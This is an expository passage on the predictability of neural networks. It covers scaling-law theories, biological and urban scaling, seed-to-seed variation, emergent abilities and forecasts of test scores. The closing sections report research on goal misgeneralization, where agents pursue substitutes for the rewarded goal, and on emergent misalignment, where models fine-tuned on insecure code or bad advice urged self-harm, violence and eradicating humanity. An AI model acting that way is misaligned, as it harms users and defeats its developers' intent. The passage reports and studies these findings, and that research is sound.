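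In d dimensions, halving the width of every patch takes 2^d times as many patches. If the function is smooth and each patch is flat, halving the width makes the error four times smaller and the loss, which grows with the square of the error, sixteen times smaller. The exponent for size is therefore 4/d. In eight dimensions it is 0.5, as in the earlier quanta example. The Pythia exponent of 0.083 would correspond to about 48 dimensions. A single exponent fits either theory if the theory's other quantity, a or d, can be chosen to match it.

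Another group of theories starts from the kernel that describes a lazy network. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan, 2020) uses the kernel to break the function a network has to learn into patterns of variation called modes. The kernel's spectrum gives the strength of each mode, which determines how much data the network needs to learn it. If the strengths follow a power law, so can the loss. As in the quanta model, the remaining loss is a sum over what the network has yet to learn. But the network learns each mode gradually, and a mode need not correspond to anything a person would call a skill.

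Language models do not keep their features fixed, so theories based on a fixed kernel may not apply to them. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) made this objection in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* and tried to derive the data exponent from the text itself. The correlation between two tokens falls with the distance n between them, roughly as n^−b. With little training data, the weak correlations at long distances are indistinguishable from noise. The noise falls as one over the square root of the number of training tokens, so a larger dataset lets the network use tokens from further back.

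They combined this with a second measurement, of how much a longer context helps. The uncertainty about the next token falls towards its minimum as n^−c when the network can use n earlier tokens. If the network quickly learns everything within its usable range, the remaining loss falls with the amount of data as

D^(−c/(2b)).

For example, a hundred times as much data reduces the noise tenfold, so if b is 1, the network can detect correlations ten times further back. Cagnetta and colleagues measured c as 0.325 for a collection of simple children's stories. Since 10^−0.325 is about 0.47, the remaining loss would fall by slightly more than half.

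Across two datasets and two kinds of language model, they reported very good agreement between the predicted and measured exponents. This is a harder test than fitting a or d afterwards, because b and c are fixed before anyone looks at the scaling law. But the test is not fully independent, because they estimated c from the losses of trained networks at different context lengths. There are far too many possible contexts to calculate it by counting words. They studied only the case where data is the limit, and left open how the loss depends on model size.

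*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) makes a related argument. It starts from Zipf's law, which states that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, and derives Heaps' law, which states that the number of different words in a text grows as a power of the text's length. With a further assumption about how the information in a text grows with its length, it derives scaling laws for data, parameters and compute. It does not explain why the information in natural language should grow in this way.

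In both of these theories, the loss is regular because the text is regular. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that the correlations fall as a power law because language has a hidden hierarchy, with words inside phrases and phrases inside sentences. On this account, the loss is smooth because the text is organized hierarchically.

A power law in the loss doesn't have to come from the data. Cagnetta and colleagues cite work by Barkeshli and colleagues, who found one in networks trained on random walks through a graph, where the data had no explicit power law. Because there are so many possible causes, observing a power law in the loss does little to identify which one produced it. Choosing between theories requires testing their other predictions, such as which tokens will improve and when.

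### Smooth laws for bodies

Weaver's main examples of organized complexity were living things, yet a well-known scaling law describes how fast they use energy. In *Body Size and Metabolism* (1932), the physiologist Max Kleiber compared animals from small birds and rats to cattle. He found that a resting animal's rate of energy use grows as about the 0.74 power of its weight, which biologists usually round to 3/4. An animal 10,000 times heavier than another uses about 1,000 times as much energy, or one tenth as much per gram.

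This law could not hold if the parts of an animal were independent. If each gram of tissue used energy at a rate unaffected by the rest of the body, an animal 10,000 times heavier would use about 10,000 times as much energy, and the exponent would be 1. A lower exponent means that the rate in each gram depends on the size of the whole animal. *A General Model for the Origin of Allometric Scaling Laws in Biology* (West, Brown and Enquist, 1997) derives the exponent of 3/4 from the way blood vessels branch to reach every part of the body. Biologists dispute this derivation, but if it is right, the smooth law results from how the parts connect.

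They also dispute the exponent. White and Seymour (2003), in *Mammalian Basal Metabolic Rate Is Proportional to Body Mass^2/3*, analysed 619 species of mammal and found a value close to 2/3, the value expected if heat loss through the skin set the rate. With that exponent, the heavier animal would use about 460 times as much energy instead of 1,000. Kolokotrones and colleagues (2010), in *Curvature in Metabolic Scaling*, argued that the relation curves slightly rather than following a pure power law, so the exponent depends on which sizes a study includes. Species of the same weight can also differ in metabolic rate by a factor of two or more. The law is still useful, but it is less exact than the straight line on the usual graph suggests.

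### Smooth laws for cities

Jane Jacobs, a writer and critic of town planning, applied Weaver's classification to cities in the last chapter of *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961). She argued that cities, like living things, pose problems of organized complexity. Her example was a neighbourhood park. How much people use it depends partly on its design, but also on who is nearby at different hours. Who is nearby depends on the homes, shops and offices around the park, and the park in turn affects how well they do.

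Jacobs thought planners had mistaken the kind of problem they faced. In her view, garden city designers treated a town as a problem of simplicity with two main variables, the amount of housing and the number of jobs. Later planners used statistics to treat residents as a disorganized population that they could sort by income and move elsewhere. Neither approach could explain why one street was lively and the next dangerous.

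Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities*, nevertheless found that many citywide totals follow power laws in population. For American cities, the exponent was 1.12 for total wages, 1.27 for new patents, 1.16 for serious crimes and 0.77 for petrol stations. These exponents imply that a city with twice the population has about 9% higher wages per person, 21% more patents per person and 15% fewer petrol stations per person.

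As with animals, the exponents themselves suggest that the parts interact. If each resident's earnings did not depend on city size, total wages would be proportional to population. Bettencourt and colleagues attributed the excess to people having more contacts in larger cities. It may instead arise because higher earners tend to live in large cities, so the exponent alone does not prove that contact between residents raises wages.

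The laws also fit less well than they first appear to. Population explained 96% of the variation in total wages and 72% of the variation in patents, both on a logarithmic scale. But a city of ten million would pay more in total wages than a town of fifty thousand even if wages per person varied at random. In *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies*, Cosma Shalizi (2011) reanalysed American data per person and found that size predicted relatively little of the difference between cities, and that other curves fitted as well as a power law. He traced the remaining effect of size largely to the specialist services that gather in big cities.

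The scaling exponent can also depend on where researchers draw city boundaries. In *Constructing Cities, Deconstructing Scaling Laws*, Arcaute and colleagues (2015) tried thousands of city definitions for England and Wales. Most quantities grew in proportion to population, but for the others the exponent changed considerably with the definition.

Jacobs could still be right even if the urban laws hold. A planner can estimate the total wages of a city of two million without knowing which of its parks will be empty after dark. As in Weaver's own examples, the same system poses both kinds of problem. A law for the total is therefore no reason to think the arrangement of the parts is unimportant.

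### One run compared with many cities

One could object that scaling laws for animals and cities describe loose trends across many bodies or places, whereas a developer can use a neural scaling law to forecast the loss of a single training run quite precisely. A biologist who knows only a mammal's weight may misjudge its energy use by tens of percent. If networks are so much more predictable than animals, perhaps they are more like a gas.

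The objection is right about the precision, but a scaling law is also a comparison between many cases. Each point on the curve is a separate network, and the developer predicts a new one from the others, just as a biologist might estimate a newly discovered mammal's energy use from that of other mammals. The main difference is that developers build all the networks in a series to nearly the same design, whereas species have evolved separately for millions of years and cities differ in climate, industry and history. Networks with different architectures and data would also scatter widely around any single curve.

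A curve that fits many cases may not describe how a single case changes. Depersin and Barthelemy (2018), in *From Global Scaling to the Dynamics of Individual Cities*, studied traffic delays in American cities over several decades. As individual cities grew, their delays did not follow the curve that described all the cities in a single year. A city's delays depended on how it had developed as well as on its population. Similarly, a network whose training changes partway through might end up with a different loss from one of the same size trained in the usual way.

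Small differences between runs with different seeds are much better evidence of disorganized complexity than a smooth curve is, but feedback can also keep a quantity steady, as it does with the curvature of a large network's loss. Similarly, a healthy person's temperature stays within about a degree of 37 °C because an elaborate system of nerves, blood vessels and sweat glands regulates it.

A smooth curve limits how much any one sudden change can affect the mean loss. Suppose a developer trains networks of many closely spaced sizes and finds no jump in the loss larger than 0.01. If gaining some ability lowers the loss by 2 on every token that needs it, an ability that appears suddenly between two of those sizes can affect at most 0.5% of tokens. That rules out a sudden improvement in something as common as basic grammar. It doesn't rule out the sudden appearance of abilities that people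 care about, such as solving equations or writing a working program, if few tokens need them.

The loss also doesn't determine which abilities a network has. In the quanta model with a at 0.5, the 50th quantum helps with about as many predictions as the 101st, 102nd and 103rd combined. A network that had learned the first 100 quanta would therefore have almost exactly the same loss as one that had learned the first 103 except the 50th. If the 50th quantum were subtraction, the second network couldn't subtract.

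## Networks with similar loss and different abilities

The quanta model's example of a network that cannot subtract comes from a calculation, not from observing a trained network. Researchers look for real networks with similar loss and different abilities by training the same network many times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and testing every copy.

If the copies are like the clients of Weaver's insurer, they will answer individual questions differently but get almost the same share right. If that share differs widely between copies, a developer cannot predict from the loss what the next copy can do.

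### Sixty thousand copies of an image classifier

The largest of these experiments closely fits the insurer's case. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small network 60,000 times to sort photographs into ten categories, then tested each trained network on the same 10,000 new photographs. The networks got 94.42% right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst were 1.4 points apart.

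Jordan tested whether some seeds produce better networks by dividing the test photographs into two halves. The quarter of copies that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Their higher scores came from chance success on particular photographs rather than a better ability to recognize things, so a developer would gain little by keeping the best copy.

Errors on different photographs were almost independent. For example, 36.2% of the copies classified one photograph correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of the copies would get both right, and 21.83% did.

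With fully independent errors, the accuracy on 10,000 photographs would have had a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. Variances add, so the part that independent errors cannot explain has a standard deviation of about

√(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.03 points.

The copies would differ by roughly this much if tested on an unlimited supply of photographs. In the formula for the variance of a mean, this corresponds to an average correlation of about five in a million between errors on different photographs. Whether a copy will recognize a particular difficult photograph can be close to a coin toss, but its overall accuracy is predictable to within a small fraction of a percentage point.

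The copies were this uniform only after long training and on photographs like their training photographs. When Jordan stopped training after four passes through the data instead of 64, the underlying accuracy varied by 0.52 points. He also trained 1,000 larger networks on a bigger collection of photographs. Their underlying accuracy varied by 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but by 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. He did not know why the variation grows when the test data differs from the training data.

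A larger network did not always give a steadier average. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a language model from Google, 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The underlying accuracy varied by 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one, whose training was unstable.

Nobody can trace how a particular seed leads to a particular set of errors, just as nobody can trace the path of one ball on Weaver's crowded table. Earlier researchers had found that changing a single bit in the starting weights makes two copies disagree as much as changing the whole seed does. Jordan repeated the experiment and confirmed this, although the result depended on how long he trained. Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, followed a network of only 83 parameters from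 almost identical starting points and found hints of both regular and chaotic behaviour, depending on the learning rate.

### A hundred copies of BERT

An earlier experiment showed that copies of BERT with the same average score can differ greatly in what they have learned. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the training examples.

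On new sentence pairs of the same kind, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested whether the copies relied on shortcuts. One shortcut is to label the first sentence as implying the second whenever the second contains only words from the first. A network that does this will answer that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor."

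On pairs like this one, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. On pairs with an added phrase, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%. But all the copies failed when the first sentence was in the passive voice, scoring between 0% and 4%.

Scores on swapped sentences would vary just as much between copies on a longer test. If every copy had a 19% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, then scores on a thousand questions would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. A standard deviation of 17 points implies an average correlation of roughly 0.2 between answers, compared with five in a million for Jordan's photographs. The answers are correlated because all of a copy's answers depend on how much it relies on the shortcut.

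Copies with and without the shortcut get almost the same score on the ordinary test because sentences on which the shortcut fails are rare in the training data. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues later named this general problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce networks that do equally well on data like the training data but behave differently elsewhere, so the developer cannot use the usual test to choose between them.

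The copies also differ in their weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up study of the same 100 networks, in which Juneja and colleagues found that the copies that used grammar lay in a different basin from those that treated a sentence as little more than a bag of words. Basins are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. Sorting the copies by basin gave essentially the same groups as sorting them by their scores on the shortcut test.

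### Language models trained from scratch

All of McCoy's copies shared the same pretraining, and McCoy and colleagues suspected that the copies would vary even more if pretraining were repeated for each one. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated the pretraining of small language models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size.

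With two exceptions, models of the same size had similar accuracy on a set of multiple-choice tests. Their individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By the end of training it was about 0.5. If two models would agree on a quarter of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that they actually agree on 62.5%. For most of the runs, then, the average was stable and the individual answers were erratic, as with Jordan's photographs.

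The exceptions were two of the ten runs at the largest size. Their loss spiked during training and their accuracy fell sharply. Van der Wal and colleagues summarized each run by statistics of its weights, such as their average size and spread, and found that the two bad runs had left the usual course long before their accuracy fell. A statistical model fitted to the smaller networks could pick out the bad runs among the larger ones, but it needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to do so reliably, which makes it more useful for diagnosis than for forecasting.

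The suite comes close to directly testing self-averaging, in which variation between seeds shrinks as networks grow. The two bad runs are evidence against self-averaging, although ten seeds at one size are weak evidence of a trend. The tests also don't show how seeds differ on harder abilities, because on several tests every model did no better than guessing.

### Abilities that a run either has or lacks

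In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters. Some runs had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, and others failed almost completely.

As the networks grew, the share of successful runs and the average score rose gradually, but the most common score jumped from the low cluster to the high one. Suppose successful runs score 80%, the others score 0%, and a larger network raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%. The average score then rises from 32% to 48%, while the most common score rises from 0% to 80%. A developer who trains one network at each size may see a sudden jump, a steady high score or no progress, depending on the seeds.

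Zhao and colleagues also studied a pretrained language model with about half a billion parameters. They replaced its output layer and its last attention layer, which combines information from different tokens, with random weights. They then continued training on different mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with 80 runs for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored close to 0% on the exam. When they made up 10%, one cluster of runs stayed near 0% and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. When they made up more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. A model three times as large reached that level in every run with only 10% exam questions.

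The runs in the low cluster of this experiment scored below the guessing rate because they had not learned to answer in the required format, so their scores are little evidence of what they knew about the exam subjects. The split into groups still matters because the training loss did not reveal it. The losses of 80 such runs formed a single smooth peak.

In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to turn English statements into questions. For "The dog that can swim does bark", the correct question is "Does the dog that can swim bark?" A network that moves the first auxiliary verb would start with "Can" instead. The question examples in the training data fitted both this rule and the correct one. With three layers, most runs scored around 70% on sentences that tell the rules apart, which means they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most runs scored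 100% and some scored 0%.

The larger networks behaved more systematically but differed more from one another, which is the opposite of self-averaging. A network with more layers had enough capacity to learn a rule properly, and the seed determined which rule it learned. Some runs learned the wrong rule even when all the other sentences in the training data favoured the correct one.

These networks were small or had only some new weights, because training a large model dozens of times costs too much. There is little evidence from larger models. Madaan and colleagues trained ten copies of a model with seven billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues cite their work as a sign that performance on unfamiliar data can still vary a lot at that size. If an outcome occurs in one run out of twenty, the chance that it never appears in ten independent runs is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

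### Emergent abilities and exact answers

Most researchers train only one model of each size, so they see a curve of scores against size rather than clusters. Some of these curves stay flat over a wide range of sizes and then rise steeply. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it.

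Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many such jumps were artifacts of how researchers scored the tests. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a ten-token answer entirely right with probability p¹⁰. This is about 0.001 when p is 0.5, 0.35 when p is 0.9, and 0.90 when p is 0.99. When researchers give credit only for a fully correct answer, a steady improvement in p looks like a long period of failure followed by a sudden success. The jump disappears if they give credit for each correct token.

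The argument's arithmetic is right, but the exact score still matters. Someone who needs a working program or a correct sum gets little from an answer with nine correct tokens out of ten. The exact score is also harder to forecast than p. If a developer predicts that p will be within 0.02 of 0.95, the share of fully correct ten-token answers could be anywhere between 48% and 74%.

The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If the tokens in an answer were always either all right or all wrong, a model with p equal to 0.9 would get 90% of its answers exactly right instead of 35%. Two models with the same average accuracy per token can therefore differ greatly in the share of answers they get exactly right. Hayek's objection to frequencies applies here on a small scale, because average accuracy leaves out how the errors are arranged.

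Zhao and colleagues tested whether their clusters were also a result of scoring. In the addition experiment, they replaced the exact score with the highest loss on any single token of the answer, which changes continuously as the network improves. The scores still formed two clusters. On the multiple-choice exam, they used the loss on the answers and again found clusters. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single peak (p < 0.001). Zhao and colleagues also report that Schaeffer and colleagues themselves found that about 8% of the most abrupt tasks in a large collection remained abrupt under other scoring.

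Both sides of the dispute were therefore partly right. Scoring can turn smooth progress into an apparent jump, but some networks really do either have an ability or lack it. Zhao and colleagues add that the size at which a jump appears in one series of models need not be the smallest size that can learn the ability. In the addition experiment, the first successful runs appeared quite suddenly, at three layers or at a certain width, well before success became the usual outcome. (An ability can also form during a run without a visible change in the mean loss, as Kangaslahti and colleagues found.)

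### Forecasts of test scores

Developers would like to forecast scores on downstream tasks, which test particular abilities, the way they forecast the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often this works on 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable forecasts. They plotted each model's score against its loss on a fixed sample of text. Scores improved smoothly and predictably, as such forecasts assume, on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend.

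The choice of text for measuring loss could reverse a conclusion. On a conversational question-answering test, one training collection looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that two research groups had used. On one test of common sense, the trend was irregular in one group's results and clean in the other's, although the groups had used some of the same training data. Their experiments differed in details such as the architecture and the number of answer choices.

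Five months later, researchers at Apple reported much better results. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out the loss and forecast scores directly from compute. They used the formula

−ln Q = A/C^α,

where Q is the share of correct answers, C is compute, and A and α are constants fitted to each test. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled Q so that guessing counts as zero. Suppose α is 0.2 and a small model scores 8%. Each tenfold increase in compute divides −ln Q by about 1.58, so the score rises to 20%, then 37%, 53% and 67%. The gains grow at first and then shrink, which gives the S-shaped curve seen on many tests.

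The ten-token example suggests why this formula might work. If an answer is right with probability p¹⁰, then −ln Q is ten times −ln p, which is the loss on a correct token. If that loss falls towards zero as a power law, −ln Q does too. But a real test averages over many questions of different difficulty, and Krajewski and colleagues defend the formula only by saying that it fits.

They fitted it to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, then used it to forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across 12 well-known tests was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

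These results are compatible with those of Lourie and colleagues. Krajewski and colleagues kept the architecture, the data mixture and the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, and chose popular tests on which their models made progress, while Lourie and colleagues asked whether a trend holds across tasks and research set-ups. Lourie and colleagues limited their conclusion to current practice and said that better methods might overcome the difficulties. A developer with one fixed recipe has good reason to trust a short extrapolation on a familiar test, but has to check the trend again after changing the recipe.

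The Apple formula does not work when every small model fails, because Krajewski and colleagues fitted it without runs that scored less than five points above guessing, which were too noisy. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving the small models help. One version gives the model a worked solution with some of the words hidden. On GSM8K, a series of models with up to 25 billion parameters scored close to zero until training compute reached about 10²² operations. With half the words visible, models with less than a thousandth of that compute scored above 7%.

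They then fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts the score from a weighted sum of the amount of help and the logarithm of compute. A given amount of help is therefore always worth the same multiple of compute. If a fifth of the solution is worth as much as ten times the compute, the researchers can use the scores of small models with hints to predict how the score will rise for larger models without them. To make a forecast, they set the amount of help to zero.

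Van Adrichem and colleagues used only models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to forecast the score of a model with a thousand times as much compute. For this forecast, the low-compute models received hints from a stronger model, which had seen the solution and influenced the choice of each token. The forecast was within 3 points of the true value, 25.9%, while a standard curve fitted to the same models without hints missed by 13 points. Across several families of models and three tests, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard method. They concentrated on cases where some models in a family scored zero, which are the hardest for the standard method.

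With hints, researchers can forecast an ability before any model in the series shows it, which the definition of emergence seemed to rule out. But someone must first write the test and the worked solutions, so the method cannot reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test for.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead makes the forecast with a neural network trained on the published training histories of many language models. The network predicts a model's future scores from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked for families of models and tasks absent from its training data. This is an example of Hayek's exception, since the network finds regularities across many complex structures without a theory of any of them. The method also supports his complaint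 about averages, since part of the case for it is that averaging the token losses discards information that helps to predict the scores.

All these forecasts predict the share of correct answers on a whole test, not which questions the model will get right. They can also mislead when scores from different runs fall into clusters. If half the runs of a model would score 80% and the other half 0%, a forecast of 40% would be right on average but wrong for every run. van Adrichem and colleagues averaged three seeds at each smaller amount of compute but had only one run at the largest, so their test cannot show how much another seed would have changed the result.

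### Similar representations

The copies described so far differ mainly in what they do on unfamiliar inputs, but their internal signals may be more alike. Researchers call the signals that a network produces for an input its representation of that input. Simon and colleagues list common representations across models among the universal phenomena that a theory of deep learning should explain. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks' representations become more alike as the networks get better, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

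The seed experiments offer some support. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read information such as a word's part of speech or a text's topic from the models' internal signals. The probes did about equally well on models with different seeds, and improved at similar points in training. Because the researchers trained a new probe for each model, this shows that the models held similar information, but not that they arranged it in the same way. According to the rainbow theory, the arrangement is also the same apart from a rotation, but the evidence for this is limited.

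Fabian Gröger and colleagues reported in 2026 that how far networks converge depends on the metric. For example, suppose two networks each represent two photographs of dogs, two of cars and two of trees as points in space. Both place each pair close together, but one puts the dogs nearer to the cars than to the trees, and the other puts them nearer to the trees. The networks match perfectly on a metric that considers only each photograph's nearest neighbour, but differ on one that compares all the distances, because they arrange the groups differently.

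Even close agreement on both metrics would not guarantee the same abilities. The hundred copies of BERT began fine-tuning with identical weights except in a small final layer, so they initially represented every sentence identically. A few passes through the same examples in different orders left some of them unable to tell who had visited whom, while others answered up to two thirds of such questions correctly.

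## Whether learned goals and behaviour can be forecast

Two networks with the same abilities can use them differently, so a developer who could forecast a network's loss and test scores would still need to know what it will use its abilities for. A system's learned goal is what its behaviour consistently aims at, which may differ from what its training rewarded. Researchers infer this goal from what the system does, so the term implies nothing about whether the system wants anything.

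### Two goals with the same reward

In reinforcement learning, two goals that lead to the same actions in every training situation earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour either one, even with more training on the same situations. Which goal the network learns then depends on other factors, such as its architecture and which features of a situation are easiest to learn. D'Amour and colleagues described the same problem for abilities and called it underspecification.

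*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem with a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only thing that earns points. The computer generates many different levels, so the agent (the network that controls the player) can't succeed by memorizing a few sequences of moves.

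In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places and tested the agent without training it further. It still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

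The agent's behaviour fitted at least two goals, moving right and reaching the wall. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. It kept running right all 114 times it got there. The system also has a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the agent's training. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall and hardly changed when a coin was visible. The agent and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, so someone who examined only the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

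Researchers had foreseen this kind of failure. Evan Hubinger had proposed a similar test in a maze, and Matthew Barnett one with keys and chests. Langosco and colleagues built both. In the maze, they trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it went to that corner even after they moved the cheese. In Barnett's game, the agent earns points by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and the reverse in the test. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, although it could use only half of them.

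These were pattern predictions. Someone who notices that one thing always accompanies the reward can expect that an agent might learn to pursue it. Predicting which of several such things it will pursue is harder. In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line, and the researchers then offered the agent a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in the reward favoured colour over shape. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour substitutes that are simple or often encountered, but leave open which ones agents are most likely to learn.

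A small change in the training levels can change the goal an agent learns. When only 2% of the CoinRun training levels had randomly placed coins, agents pursued the coin far more often in the test. If an agent that ignores the coin misses it in half of those levels and succeeds everywhere else, its average reward is 9.9 instead of 10. Pursuing the coin and ignoring it can therefore differ by only 1% in average reward.

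The amount of variety needed in training also differs from case to case. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that, in a replication of the CoinRun experiment, placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In the cheese maze, the agent kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region.

All the main failures in Langosco and colleagues' experiments recurred across several seeds, so anyone who had trained a few agents could have forecast what the next one would do. Hayek allowed for this kind of forecast when he conceded that statistics works on a population of whole structures (here, the trained agents). Developers can't always count on it, because BERT acquired different abilities under different seeds.

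### Fine-tuning on bad code

Langosco and colleagues deliberately made two goals coincide, but Jan Betley and colleagues found their result by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). In work reported in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and argued for eradicating humanity. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended.

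*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which Betley and colleagues presented the same bad code as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Counting the flaws in the code couldn't have predicted this, because the two datasets had the same flaws and differed in how the answer related to the request.

Other researchers have produced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) covers three such models, which were each asked 168 unrelated questions eight times. The model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the one trained on financial advice 34.5%, and the one trained on sports advice 27.3%.

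These rates vary greatly from one model to another. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each kind, they compared the rate before fine-tuning, r, with the rate afterwards, r′, and calculated

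Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r).

If a model deceives in 20% of its answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, Δ is 0.5, because the rate rose by half as much as it could have. The average Δ ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size.

Some of this variation may come from the experiment's design. Domingues and colleagues trained a small set of added weights rather than the whole network, and in Qwen3.8-27B these left much of the machinery for combining tokens untouched. Ministral-3-14B also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. The researchers trained each combination of model and dataset with only one seed, so their results don't show how much the figures depend on the seed.

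A single misalignment rate also doesn't show which behaviours have changed. Domingues and colleagues tested every fine-tuned model on eight questions from Betley's original work. Among pairs of models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. In their experiments, models fine-tuned on the insecure-code dataset had an average rate of 0.00 on Betley's questions, even though discrimination rose by 0.18. Still, Betley's rate correlated strongly with the overall size of the change (rank correlation 0.84). A forecast of the rate would therefore be useful, but a developer couldn't tell from it whether to expect more deception or more abuse.

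Small features of the data matter too. Li and colleagues rewrote datasets of advice as code, and a dataset of code as advice, without changing the content. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover from misalignment after seeing only a few good examples. Differences in answer length explained most of this quick recovery. Once the researchers removed these differences, they could push the models into misalignment and back repeatedly.

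### Explanations of emergent misalignment

The most common explanation is based on personas. A language model learns to continue text written by many kinds of people, including malicious ones. Secretly insecure code is more typical of a malicious writer than of a helpful assistant, so fine-tuning on it may strengthen the signals the network uses to imitate malicious characters, which also affect its other answers.

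Experiments on the network's internal signals support this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in the signals of a model before fine-tuning. Removing the signals' components along these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without this fine-tuning raised its misalignment to as much as 45.4%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), a similar intervention reduced misalignment in already fine-tuned models to as little as about 1%.

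Li and colleagues dispute that a single direction explains the effect. They compared directions associated with misalignment in models fine-tuned on different datasets. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar, with an average cosine of 0.77, but those for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, with an average of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. The directions may therefore agree mainly when the datasets have a similar format.

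Two other explanations involve damage to abilities or training the model already had. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also makes the model worse at keeping different characters apart. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) discusses the possibility that fine-tuning overwrites some of the model's earlier safety training. These explanations can all be partly right. Domingues and colleagues point out that researchers have tested them on different models, data and training methods, which makes it hard to choose between them.

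### Forecasts from the fine-tuning data

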